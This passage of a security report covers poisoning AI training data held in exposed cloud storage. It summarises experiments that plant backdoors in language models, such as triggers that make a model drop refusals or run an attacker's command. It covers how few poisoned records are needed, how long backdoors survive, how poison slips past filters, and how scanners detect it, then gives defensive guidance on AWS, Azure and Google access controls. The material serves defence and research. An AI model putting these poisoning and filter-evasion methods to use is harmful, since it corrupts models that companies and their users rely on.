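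The lack of reports is evidence against widespread poisoning. Suppose, for illustration, that one poisoning in twenty became public. If ten companies had each suffered one, there would still be about a 60 per cent chance that no case had become public. If a hundred had, the chance would be below 1 per cent. A campaign on the scale of the 2019 card thefts would almost certainly have left some public trace, especially if the attackers carelessly broke training jobs or deleted whole datasets. However, a few careful attacks on particular companies could easily have gone unreported.

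Dataset poisoning may also be rare, because criminals who can write to a company's storage often have faster ways to make money from that access. Poisoning makes most sense for an attacker who wants a particular model to fail in a particular way and is willing to wait for the next training run.

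## Experiments on how much poisoned data changes a model

There is no public case of a model poisoned through open storage, so the evidence on how altered records affect a model comes from experiments in which researchers add the bad records themselves. A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to create a simple backdoor, even in a very large training set. More complicated behaviour seems to need far more poisoned documents, and later training on clean data removes some backdoors but not others.

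### 250 documents in models of four sizes

A language model first learns from a huge general collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1 per cent. That would make large models harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch.

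The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). The team trained each on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much and twice as much text, which gave eight combinations of model and dataset. It trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, three times each with different random seeds.

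Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The attack was meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team gave each model 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, which measures how unpredictable the text is and is high for gibberish. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text was visibly degraded at that point.

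The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, and the increase had passed 200 by the end of training. It didn't work with 100 documents, so the threshold for this backdoor lies somewhere between 100 and 250.

The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is a tiny part of the training text, and the part shrinks as the model grows:

| Parameters | Training text at 20 tokens per parameter | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
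|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

Under the earlier assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1 per cent of the training data, poisoning the largest model would have taken 260 million tokens. That is about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment, roughly 600 times the number it actually used.

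Model size and dataset size grew together, so the table alone can't separate their effects. Larger models learn more from each example, and this could have happened to cancel out the dilution of the poisoned data. The runs with half and twice the text changed the amount of clean data while keeping model size fixed, and the attack still worked about equally well. These runs cover only a fourfold range of dataset sizes and the two smaller model sizes.

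Souly and colleagues also tested a wider range of poisoned shares, from 0.1 to 5 per cent. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued training it on data that included poisoned examples, which taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, rather than on their share of the data.

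### Fine-tuning a model to drop its refusals

A company with an open bucket is more likely to be fine-tuning a model than pretraining one, so the study's fine-tuning experiments are closer to the retailer's case. The team started with Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which normally refuses harmful requests. The poisoned data was meant to teach the model to comply with such requests when they came with a trigger phrase.

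The training sets had between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. A varying number were harmless questions with ordinary answers, and the rest were harmful questions. Half of the harmful questions had the trigger and a harmful answer, and the other half had no trigger and a refusal.

The team closely examined one of the resulting models, which had been trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. With the trigger, it complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests. It refused all of them without the trigger and 93 per cent with a similar but incorrect phrase.

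Across all the Llama runs, the amount of clean data made little difference. Souly and colleagues summarised the results with a fitted formula, in which *n* is the size of the training set and *k* the number of poisoned examples:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

With 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of 61 per cent in a set of 1,000 and 49 per cent in a set of 100,000. About three more poisoned examples would offset the hundredfold increase in data. The formula is only a rough guide. Its maximum is 86 per cent, although the model above reached 96, and the team warns that other equations could fit the same results.

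The team repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's public fine-tuning service. The model also learned to comply with harmful requests, but it needed more poisoned examples than Llama. The team couldn't establish why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains models. When the poisoned examples taught the model to switch to German, the attack's success rate passed 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 of them, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

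"Near-constant" in the study's title applies only while other settings, such as the learning rate, stay the same. The learning rate controls how far each example moves the model's parameters. In the German experiment, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success rose from 20 to 90 as the team lowered the learning rate from its highest setting to its lowest. A low learning rate therefore gives a model a little protection, even if its owner chose that rate for reasons unrelated to security.

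### Why 250 is not a general figure

Writing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, and switching languages isn't much more complex. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. Their largest model is also far smaller than today's leading ones.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, attempted a harder attack. They tried to make an AI agent, which carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer, run an attacker's command whenever a trigger appeared. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Poisoned documents made up 0.1 per cent of this text, and the later training that turned the models into agents used only clean data.

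The results depended heavily on the trigger. The largest model ran the command for 92.7 per cent of test requests when the trigger was a kind of file path that could turn up in a user's own request, and for 10.5 per cent when it was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to slip into the task. Both figures count a request if the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

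In this experiment, 0.1 per cent was about 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times the 250 that were enough to make a model produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the 4-billion-parameter model, and the agent then ran the command for 1.4 per cent of requests. That result comes from a single run with the weaker trigger, so it may understate what a small number of documents can do. Still, making an agent run a command seems to take much more poisoned data than making a model produce gibberish, at least in pretraining.

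Some planted behaviour depends on the share of poisoned examples rather than their absolute number. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the attacker fine-tunes a model on short, ordinary-looking answers that give it a hidden bias in favour of something, such as the United Kingdom. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, both 40% poisoned.

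The difference probably has to do with the trigger. Clean examples almost never contain a rare trigger phrase, so adding more of them does little to change how the model responds to it. A general fondness doesn't depend on a trigger, so every clean answer shows the model how to respond without that fondness, and more clean data can dilute it.

### Whether backdoors survive later training

Models usually go through several rounds of training, and clean rounds may follow a poisoned one. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama on the poisoned examples first, the backdoor had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples. They also imitated safety training by giving their German-switching models examples of the correct response. With about 100 such examples, the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo fell below 30 per cent, and somewhat longer training of this kind brought it close to zero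 on Pythia.

Clean fine-tuning worked less well in other studies. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tested ordinary backdoors in AI agents and found that clean fine-tuning removed only about half of the effect. Later reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results, didn't remove the rest. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over a competitor, with no trigger, and clean fine-tuning removed most of it.

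| Study | Model size | Planted behaviour | Later clean training | Effect before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | Running an attacker's command | Safety preferences, then reinforcement learning | 92.0% before, 92.7% after |
| *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* | 7 billion | Backdoor in an agent | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 100% before, 40% after fine-tuning, 44% at the end |
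| The same | 3 billion | The same | The same | 100% before, 49% after fine-tuning, 55% at the end |
| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | Preferring one company | Chat and safety fine-tuning | 19 points of bias before, 2.6 after |

The small rises during reinforcement learning are within the range of chance, since the study tested 100 triggered inputs at each point.

The same reasoning about triggers partly explains this, because chat training gives a model many chances to unlearn a general preference but hardly any to unlearn a response to a phrase that doesn't appear in the training data. It doesn't explain why harmless examples erased Llama's backdoor, since they contained neither the trigger nor any harmful requests. The large amount of clean training may have mattered there, but few companies would follow a poisoned fine-tuning run with 100,000 clean examples.

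The studies also found opposite effects of model size. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the command backdoor grew stronger with every increase in size, from 13.1 per cent of requests in the smallest model to 92.7 per cent in the largest. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the share of the planted preference that survived fine-tuning fell from about 40 per cent in the smallest to under 15 per cent in the two largest. Both trends could be real, because the planted behaviours were so different, but neither is a safe basis for predicting how models hundreds of times larger would behave.

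All these experiments used clean data for the later training. If the retailer keeps next month's conversations in the same open bucket, a stranger can poison them too, and the later training may strengthen the backdoor.

### What write access adds to the attack

Most research on poisoning assumes an attacker who plants text on the open web and hopes that a model's developer collects it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Carlini and colleagues, did much to show that this could work, through expired domains and well-timed edits to Wikipedia. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, about $60 would have bought enough domains to control 0.01 per cent of either of two well-known image datasets. In the smaller one, LAION-400M, that would be around 40,000 of some 400 million images. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from the 2023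 paper that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a large public training dataset.

Most of the poisoned text that an attacker posts on the web is lost before it reaches a training dataset. Graf and colleagues estimated the losses for text posted in website comments. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of the planted comments survived when software extracted the text of a page, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the filters of a public dataset. At these rates, about 0.13 per cent of pages would yield a poisoned document, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into such a dataset.

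One real case is consistent with most pages being lost between a web crawl and the training dataset built from it. Zhang and colleagues looked for the output of Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Common Crawl had stored 36 pages from one such maze in two of its 2025 collections. Only one of the 36 was in FineWeb, a widely used training dataset built from Common Crawl.

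Someone who can write to the stored dataset skips all of this. If a training job reads the whole folder, it trains on all 250 planted records. Even a stranger who can only add files, for example through a WRITE grant in an S3 access control list, can do what the researchers did in most of these experiments.

An attacker with permission to replace files can also rewrite the answers and leave the questions alone. The number of records stays the same, so counting them won't reveal the change. The attacker can raise the poisoned share by deleting clean records. If 100 of a file's 10,000 records are poisoned, deleting 9,000 clean ones takes the share from 1 per cent to 10. The results from Souly and colleagues suggest that this would hardly affect a backdoor with a rare trigger, but it could matter a great deal for a hidden preference of the kind that Draganov and colleagues planted, which needs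 a large share. Most of the training sets Draganov and colleagues used were poisoned throughout. That would be almost impossible to arrange on the open web, but anyone who can overwrite "train.jsonl" could do it.

The stranger also controls where the records appear in the file. In the Llama experiments, poisoned examples worked best when they were spread evenly through training. When they all came at the end, 100 or more still worked if the learning rate stayed constant, but they had little effect if it fell during training. Whether someone can poison a model by adding lines to the end of a file may therefore depend on whether the training job shuffles its data, a setting the owner probably chose without considering security.

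The retailer is more likely than the compiler of a web dataset to come across poisoned records by reading a random sample. In a file of 5,000 support conversations, 100 poisoned records make up 2 per cent, so a person who reads 100 records at random has about an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The same check on the training data of the largest model in the 72-model study would almost certainly find none. The reader still has to recognise a poisoned record, though, and a good imitation of a support conversation may look normal.

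### Plain damage to quality

An attacker may simply want to make a model worse, or may damage it by accident. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied this kind of harm in language models. They corrupted a known share of the pretraining text, trained a clean model of the same size for comparison, and tested both on clean text. Their measure of damage, Δ, is the relative increase in perplexity:

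Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

Higher perplexity on clean text means a worse model. The damage, Δ, roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C × ε^a, where ε is the corrupted share of the training data and C and a are fitted to the results. C and a both changed with model size and training length, so values measured on one model don't apply to another.

The exponent a determines how dangerous a small amount of bad data is. Suppose that corrupting 1 per cent of the text raises perplexity by 5 per cent. If a is 2, corrupting 0.1 per cent raises it by only 0.05 per cent, which nobody would notice. If a is 0.6, the same amount of corruption raises it by about 1.3 per cent.

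Halder and colleagues proved that under common smoothness assumptions, the exponent a should normally be 2. A model near its best setting is like a ball at the bottom of a bowl, where a small sideways push barely lifts it. The fitted exponents weren't whole numbers, so something in real training must break those assumptions. The team suggests the cause is rare examples with unusually large influence.

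They worked this idea out in a much simpler statistical model, where a depends on a number q that is lower when extreme examples are more common. If the amount of data grows only as fast as the number of things to learn, a is q/(q+2). If data is plentiful, a is 2 − 2/q. When q is 3, a is 0.6 in the first case and about 1.3 in the second, so a little bad data does relatively more harm where data is scarce. This may be a concern for small fine-tuning sets, but the result comes from a form of linear regression, which is very different from fine-tuning a language model.

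A simpler example makes it easier to compare wrong labels with deleted records. Suppose the retailer also trains a program to separate complaints from other messages, and a vandal flips 10 per cent of the labels at random. The average difference between the labels of the two groups then shrinks to 80 per cent of its true size. In basic statistics, detecting this smaller difference takes about 1.6 times as many examples (1/0.8²), so flipping 10 per cent of the labels does about as much harm as deleting 36 per cent of the records at random. Flipping 30 per cent is like deleting 84 per cent, and at 50 per cent the labels carry no information.

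These calculations assume that the attacker picks records at random. If 2 per cent of the messages are about refunds and an attacker flips the labels on only those, the program could misclassify nearly every refund message while its overall accuracy falls by about two points. If the attacker deleted the refund messages instead, the program would have to classify new ones without any examples to learn from.

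Owners may struggle to tell such damage from normal variation in training. Souly and colleagues gave Llama 100 easy science questions before and after fine-tuning. The original model answered 95 per cent correctly. After fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples, it scored 50 per cent, partly because it no longer tended to reply with just the letter of an answer. The version with 100 poisoned examples scored 75 per cent, so the backdoored model looked better on this test than the clean fine-tuned one.

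### How well data filters catch poison

Companies that train on web text use filters to remove spam, duplicates and badly written pages. Zhang and colleagues tested whether these filters also remove poison. They collected the output of Poison Fountain, a service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to AI companies' crawlers. In a sample they checked by hand, 66.5 per cent of the code documents had real defects, such as reversed logic. A public filter for code let through 93.6 per cent of the service's code and 95.0 per cent of ordinary GitHub code.

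The results for text varied much more. Three public filters let through 0.1, 13.0 and 50.8 per cent of Poison Fountain's text. But they let through similar or lower shares of genuine technical documentation, at 0.2, 0.3 and 55.3 per cent. The filters were detecting the style of technical writing, regardless of whether it was true. The team also ran three published poisoning attacks through the filters, and the poisoned versions passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the clean originals. The team didn't train any models on the collected text, so the study doesn't show what the text would do to a model.

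Filters for fine-tuning data have done poorly as well. One common method flags text with high perplexity, on the theory that poisoned text reads oddly. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), this method caught only 2.8 per cent of one set of poisoned examples when allowed to flag up to 5 per cent of the clean ones. The poisoned examples were more predictable than the clean ones, the opposite of what the filter assumes. Flagging unusually predictable text might work better against that attack, but an attacker could then write less predictable text.

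*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model judge on crowdsourced data. Most of the set-ups found no poisoned examples. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples that a filter finds with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned.

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 data-level defences against their attack, and none reliably stopped it. In one, they told a language model exactly how the attack worked and what it was meant to promote, and asked it to remove suspicious examples. In another, a different model reworded every answer.

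Better filters may be possible for some kinds of data. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for training sets that pair images with text. The filter found at least 90 per cent of the poisoned examples in each of 19 attacks, while three older filters averaged 46.9, 36.5 and 7.4 per cent. The filter's developers ran these tests against attacks that weren't designed to evade it, so it might find fewer poisoned examples in attacks that were.

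Any of these filters would have to run just before training, because a stranger can edit the retailer's file after the cleaning script has run.

### Finding a backdoor in the finished model

An owner who can't trust the data can test the model instead, but ordinary tests miss a backdoor if its trigger is unknown. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for three signs of a backdoor. It relies partly on models memorising some of their training data. A model generating text without a prompt may reproduce pieces of the poisoned examples, which the scanner can use to reconstruct the trigger.

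*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is a far better record than most of the data filters have. But 13 clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25 per cent chance of correctly clearing all 13.

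The scanner's approach suits backdoors with a fixed trigger phrase that the model has seen many times. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the free-writing step on a subtler backdoor, which responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter and had no set wording. Of the 512 texts the model produced, only one related to Harry Potter, and it wouldn't have set off the backdoor.

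Draganov and colleagues tested audits in which another AI model questions the suspect model. The audits sometimes revealed that somebody had tampered with the model, even though filters had passed the training data. They worked less well when the model showed the planted preference only after a password.

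## Finding and closing exposed training storage

Data filters and backdoor scanners miss many poisoning attacks, so a company is safer if strangers can't write to its training data. It has to find the storage its training jobs read, work out who can write there, and close any openings without cutting off people who need access. AWS's tools are good at detecting buckets whose rules allow public access, but leaked keys and signed links are much harder to find. No independent test appears to have measured how many exposed training datasets any of these tools catch.

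### Listing the storage that training jobs read

The records of past training jobs are the best place to start, because SageMaker and Bedrock both keep the storage address that each job read from. These records don't show where the data was before that, so an engineer also has to read the code that prepared it. The retailer's list might look like this:

| Storage | Why it matters | Where to find the address |
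|---|---|---|
| Cleaned training file | The job trains on it directly | Job record |
| Validation file | Changes to it could hide a fall in quality | Job record |
| Raw conversations | The cleaning script turns them into training data | Cleaning script |
| Labelling firm's corrections | A script merges them into the training file | Merging script |
| Last year's experimental copy | An engineer may train on it again | Old notebooks, or a search of all buckets for similar file names |

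Forgotten copies can have the same fault as the original, as Twilio found when it checked its backup bucket. A company can also acquire open storage when it buys another business. In an AWS example, an engineer checks the acquired business's accounts and finds a bucket with a public write policy.

If a job reads from a partner's bucket, the retailer usually can't inspect the bucket's settings. It can instead copy the data into its own bucket, check it there and train only on the copy. Later changes to the partner's bucket then can't affect the model, although the copy may already include tampered files.

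Some products build the list automatically. Palo Alto Networks says a page in its Prisma Cloud software shows all of a customer's training datasets and the types of data in them. Google Cloud's *AI Protection overview* describes a similar inventory of models and data sources, but it doesn't support "shadow AI", Google's term for AI projects that the company hasn't approved or doesn't manage. Those projects may well have the most careless permissions. *Demystifying AI Security Posture Management* (chrisjeffreyuk, 2025), a post on Microsoft's security blog, names five services in which Microsoft's software can discover AI projects. The list includes Bedrock but not SageMaker, so a company that trains models in SageMaker should check that the inventory includes those models.

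### Working out who can write

Reading a bucket's rules one at a time is unreliable, because a policy can look strict and still be public. An example policy in AWS's *Understanding S3 Block Public Access* requires the requester to be a user named Alice in the finance department, belong to an AWS organisation, use two-factor authentication and a secure connection, and connect from a particular private network address. Any stranger can meet these conditions by creating a user called Alice in their own AWS account, with their own organisation and private network. The policy grants only read access, but the same conditions would also fail to keep strangers out if it allowed uploads.

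AWS checks policies with an internal tool called Zelkova, which translates a policy into a logical formula that is true exactly when the policy allows a request. AWS illustrates this with a customer who wants to keep one account out of a bucket and mistakenly writes a rule that allows everyone else in. The formula is:

(Resource = the bucket) ∧ (Principal ≠ the unwanted account)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the principal is whoever sends the request. Zelkova compares this formula with one for a reference policy that allows anonymous access. If the customer's policy is more permissive, Zelkova classes it as public. The comparison covers every possible request, whereas a person testing a policy by hand can try only a few.

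A yes-or-no answer still doesn't identify who has access. IAM Access Analyzer, which AWS launched in December 2019, uses Zelkova to produce a list. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, explain the method with a small example. A policy allows requests from networks A and B, and requests by organisation 2 from anywhere. It also refuses requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1. There are nine combinations:

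| Requester | From network A | From network B | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation 1 | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Organisation 2 | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Anyone else | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

Real policies have far too many combinations to list. The method therefore starts with the broadest description, "anyone from anywhere", and uses Zelkova to check whether narrower descriptions would cover all the access the policy allows. If so, it splits the description by network or organisation and checks again. Here it ends with three findings: anyone on network A, organisation 2, and organisation 1 on network B. The second finding slightly overstates the access, because organisation 2 can't get in from network B. But together the findings always cover every request the policy allows, so an engineer who finds each one acceptable can accept the whole policy.

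This kind of analysis could be very slow in theory. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, class the problem as PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. On real policies, though, the analysis seems fast enough. AWS's researchers picked 1,387 policies at random from those in use and tested the 165 most complicated. The analysis took less than 0.43 seconds per finding for all but one policy, which took about 2.3 seconds.

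### What a public-or-private check misses

AWS also has a simpler check, *s3-bucket-public-write-prohibited*. A bucket passes if neither its policy nor its ACL allows public writes, or if Block Public Access overrides whichever one does. The check can run on a schedule and whenever a bucket's settings change. Few of its alerts should be for buckets that are open on purpose because, as AWS notes, there is rarely a reason to let everyone write to a bucket.

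Access Analyzer covers more ground. According to AWS's *Reviewing bucket access using IAM Access Analyzer for S3*, each finding gives the source of the access, such as a policy or an ACL, and its level. "Write" covers creating, changing and deleting files. "Permissions" means that outsiders can change the access rules, so an engineer should treat it as equally serious. Neither tool covers every way in:

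| Way to write to the bucket | Public-write check | Access Analyzer | Another way to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy or ACL that admits everyone | Yes | Yes | |
| A policy that admits a named outside account | No | Yes | |
| A role inside the company with too many permissions | No | No | A review of account permissions |
| A leaked access key | No | No | A search for leaked credentials |
| A leaked presigned link | No | No | The same search |

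Both tools also have gaps that are easy to overlook. Access Analyzer needs a separate analyser in every region where the company has buckets. It doesn't analyse policies attached to another account's access points, which are extra addresses for a bucket, each with its own rules. The public-write check doesn't evaluate changes to an account-wide block, which AWS covers with a second check. AWS's *s3-account-level-public-access-blocks* warns that this second check returns "insufficient data" if nobody has turned the block on, and that some buckets may then be public. An administrator who searches only for failed checks would miss them.

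A policy that admits a wide range of internet addresses can also pass a public-access check if the range is below the threshold for "public". *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) describes such a threshold as part of Zelkova's definition of "public".

On Azure, the main difficulty is that nobody can list the signed links in circulation. Trend Micro notes that owners can't check the links' expiry times from Azure's console or command line. Tenable's *4.5 Ensure that Shared Access Signature Tokens Expire Within an Hour* describes a check for long-lived links but notes that Tenable's scanner has not performed it. A company that skims a list of compliance checks might think the scanner had covered the links. An owner who has set a maximum lifetime for links and turned on logging can use a query from Microsoft to search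 the logs for links that exceed it, but a leaked link that nobody has used yet may not appear in the logs.

### Ranking findings by the models at risk

A large company may have more alerts than it can deal with quickly. Datadog found in 2024 that 1.48 per cent of buckets were public. At that rate, a company with 5,000 buckets would have 74 public ones, many of which may serve website images as intended. An engineer who knows that one of them supplies data for next week's fine-tuning job can deal with that bucket first.

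Several products try to link exposed storage to the models trained on it. Datadog's *Bedrock custom models should not train from publicly accessible s3 buckets* describes a rule that checks whether a Bedrock model was trained on data from a public bucket. The rule covers any publicly accessible bucket, so some alerts may concern data that strangers can read but not change. Palo Alto Networks' *What is Cortex Cloud AI Security?* advertises a map of the links between data, models and cloud resources, which should let an engineer trace an open bucket to the models that depend on it.

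Microsoft's software also looks for attack paths, which are chains of weaknesses that lead to something valuable. *Exposing hidden threats across the AI development lifecycle in the cloud* (Kestenberg, 2025) gives the example of a vulnerable machine on Google Cloud through which an intruder could reach a model's training data. The storage itself might not be public, so a search for open buckets alone would miss the risk.

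Some risk rankings are designed mainly to address leaks. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Security Posture Management* describes how the company's software prioritizes systems that process sensitive data, such as personal or payment details. The sensitivity of data is a poor guide to the harm from poisoning it. A set of product photos may contain nothing private, but if it trains a model that detects counterfeit goods, a stranger who changes the labels could get fakes past the model.

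For poisoning risk, it makes more sense to rank buckets by what the models trained on them do and how soon those models will next train. The retailer should fix the bucket behind a model that approves refunds automatically before the bucket behind one that sorts complaints for staff to read. A bucket where strangers can replace files should usually come before one where they can only add them, unless the training job reads every file in the folder.

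### Whether AI-specific tools add anything

Critics can fairly object that these products repackage ordinary storage checks. AWS's public-write check would flag a publicly writable training bucket whatever it contained. To fix the Bedrock problem, Datadog advises restricting public access to the bucket and links to AWS's usual instructions. Microsoft's *AI security posture management* lists four AI checks on configuration code, all of which concern access to Azure's AI services rather than training storage.

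Vendors describe AI posture management products as extensions of older ones. Mathur (2024) writes in *AI-SPM Now Generally Available* that the new category takes elements from three existing kinds of security software. Microsoft includes AI posture management in its general cloud product, but only in the paid version, which chrisjeffreyuk priced in December 2025 at $5.11 a month per billable resource.

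Orca Security favours the specialised tools, arguing that standard checks don't recognise training datasets as a distinct kind of asset. It would rate a public bucket of log files as a medium risk, but a public bucket of 50,000 labelled medical images as critical. The tool finds the same fault in both buckets, but adds information showing which is more urgent. Orca sells such a tool, but the argument is sound for a company with many public buckets and several teams that train models.

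A smaller company can get much of the same benefit by labelling its buckets. Datadog's *Public GCS bucket exposes crown jewel* describes an ordinary rule that flags a public Google bucket if the company has tagged it as business-critical. The retailer could tag every bucket on its list of training storage and use a rule like that. Tags go out of date when an engineer points a job at a new bucket, so the value of an automatic map depends largely on how often that happens. It also depends on how many buckets are public, since a company that blocks public access everywhere has few left to rank.

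### Closing the hole without stopping the work

The broadest protection is a block on public access that individual teams can't remove. AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access now supports organization-level enforcement* (November 2025) announced that one policy can apply this block to every account in an organisation, including accounts that join later. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 policies*, the policy turns on all four Block Public Access settings together and overrides account-level settings. If an administrator detaches the policy, each account returns to its earlier settings, including any unsafe ones.

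Some buckets have to be public, such as those that serve a website. AWS suggests moving them into dedicated accounts that the company exempts from the block on public access. The company should keep training data out of those accounts. If it publishes a dataset, it can put a copy in an exempt account and train only on the private original, so that a mistake in the public copy's permissions can't affect the model.

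Google has a similar organisation-wide rule, and Trend Micro explains how to check that it is in force. Google can also remove public access automatically after its scanner finds an open bucket, but the customer has to enable this. According to Google Cloud's *Enable public bucket remediation*, the account that makes the repairs needs permission to change access for any user in the organisation. An intruder who took over that account could do far more damage than a stranger with access to one open bucket, so a company may reasonably prefer to prevent public access and repair any remaining buckets by hand.

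Partners who only download data can use short-lived, read-only links. On Azure, a user delegation SAS is the best choice because it can't grant permissions its creator lacks, according to Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS*. If the company creates its links from an account that can read the data but not change it, nobody can use one to write, even if an engineer selects write permission by mistake. The retailer's training job should also have read-only access to its data.

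Partners who send data need an upload area that training jobs don't read. A program can check that each new file has the right format and a plausible number of records, and an employee can read a sample. Only this program should have permission to copy approved files into the training folder. The checks won't catch every well-written forgery, but the restricted permission prevents outsiders from changing approved files or adding their own directly to the training folder.

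Leaked keys need replacing, ideally without stopping the jobs that use them. With an AWS key, an engineer can create a second key, move the jobs to it, and deactivate the first before deleting it. If a forgotten job then fails, the engineer can briefly reactivate the old key while moving that job too. If a stranger appears to be using the key, the company should disable it immediately, even if that interrupts jobs.

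Replacing an Azure account key is more disruptive. Besides breaking partners' links, it can affect applications and services that depend on the key, warns iCompaas, a compliance company. Owners can instead forbid the use of account keys. According to Microsoft, Azure then rejects all account and service SAS links, including leaked ones the owner doesn't know about, but still accepts user delegation links. But Azure's logs don't distinguish between the kinds of link, so owners can't easily tell in advance which partners will lose access.

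### One finding from alert to verified fix

After an engineer attaches the retailer's careless policy, which lets anyone upload to "support/clean/", Access Analyzer should list the bucket as public within 30 minutes. The listing should show "bucket policy" as the source of the access and "Write" as the level. A security engineer looks up the bucket in the list of training storage, sees that the customer-service model will next train on it in four days, and pauses that job because a stranger may already have changed the data.

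The engineer then clicks "Block all public access". This keeps strangers out, but it also locks out the labelling firm, which relied on the public-access policy. The finding changes to "resolved" and disappears from the list, even though that policy is still attached to the bucket. If the engineer stopped here, the bucket would be exposed again as soon as somebody removed the block, perhaps to let the labelling firm back in.

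The engineer therefore replaces the policy with one that names the firm's AWS account and allows uploads only to a new folder. These are the lines that change:

```
"Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:root"},
"Action": "s3:PutObject",
"Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::retailer-data/support/incoming/*"
```

Here "root" means the firm's whole account, so the firm still decides which of its staff can upload. Before saving the policy, the engineer can preview its effect in the S3 console. According to AWS's *Previewing access in Amazon S3 console*, the preview marks outside access as "New" if the change would introduce it. The preview should show one new finding, for the labelling firm, and no public access. After saving the policy, the engineer archives that finding to record that the access is intentional.

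The engineer can test the fix with three uploads. An anonymous upload to "support/clean/" should fail, and so should one from the labelling firm. The firm's upload to "support/incoming/" should succeed. The test files need new names so they can't overwrite real data if the fix hasn't worked. If the engineer had used an account-wide block, Access Analyzer might take up to six hours to update its findings, so an unchanged finding before then wouldn't prove the fix had failed.

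The retailer also has to correct the script that created the bucket. Otherwise, the next time the script runs, it will try to attach the old policy and fail because of the block.

### Checks before deployment

Many companies define their cloud storage in configuration files, which tools such as Terraform use to create it. A scanner can check these files before any bucket exists. One Datadog check requires AWS templates to block public bucket policies explicitly. AWS has blocked these policies on new buckets by default since 2023, so some warnings will be about buckets that would be safe anyway. Datadog also checks for Google buckets open to "allUsers" or "allAuthenticatedUsers".

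These checks cover only the configuration files. An engineer can still make the bucket public later through the web console, so the company also needs to check the live settings. Palo Alto Networks' *GCP Storage buckets are publicly accessible to all users* pairs its Terraform check with a matching rule for storage already in use.

Palo Alto Networks checks whether an Azure configuration sets a recommended maximum lifetime for signed links. Anyone who creates a link that lasts longer than the maximum sees a warning, and Azure records the event if logging is on. The warning probably prevents some accidents, but an engineer who doesn't want to keep renewing links could ignore it.

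A separate scan should look for keys, tokens and signed links in code, notebooks and datasets. It works best before an engineer publishes anything, and it has to include old versions of files. The company should cancel any working key the scan finds.

### How well the tools work

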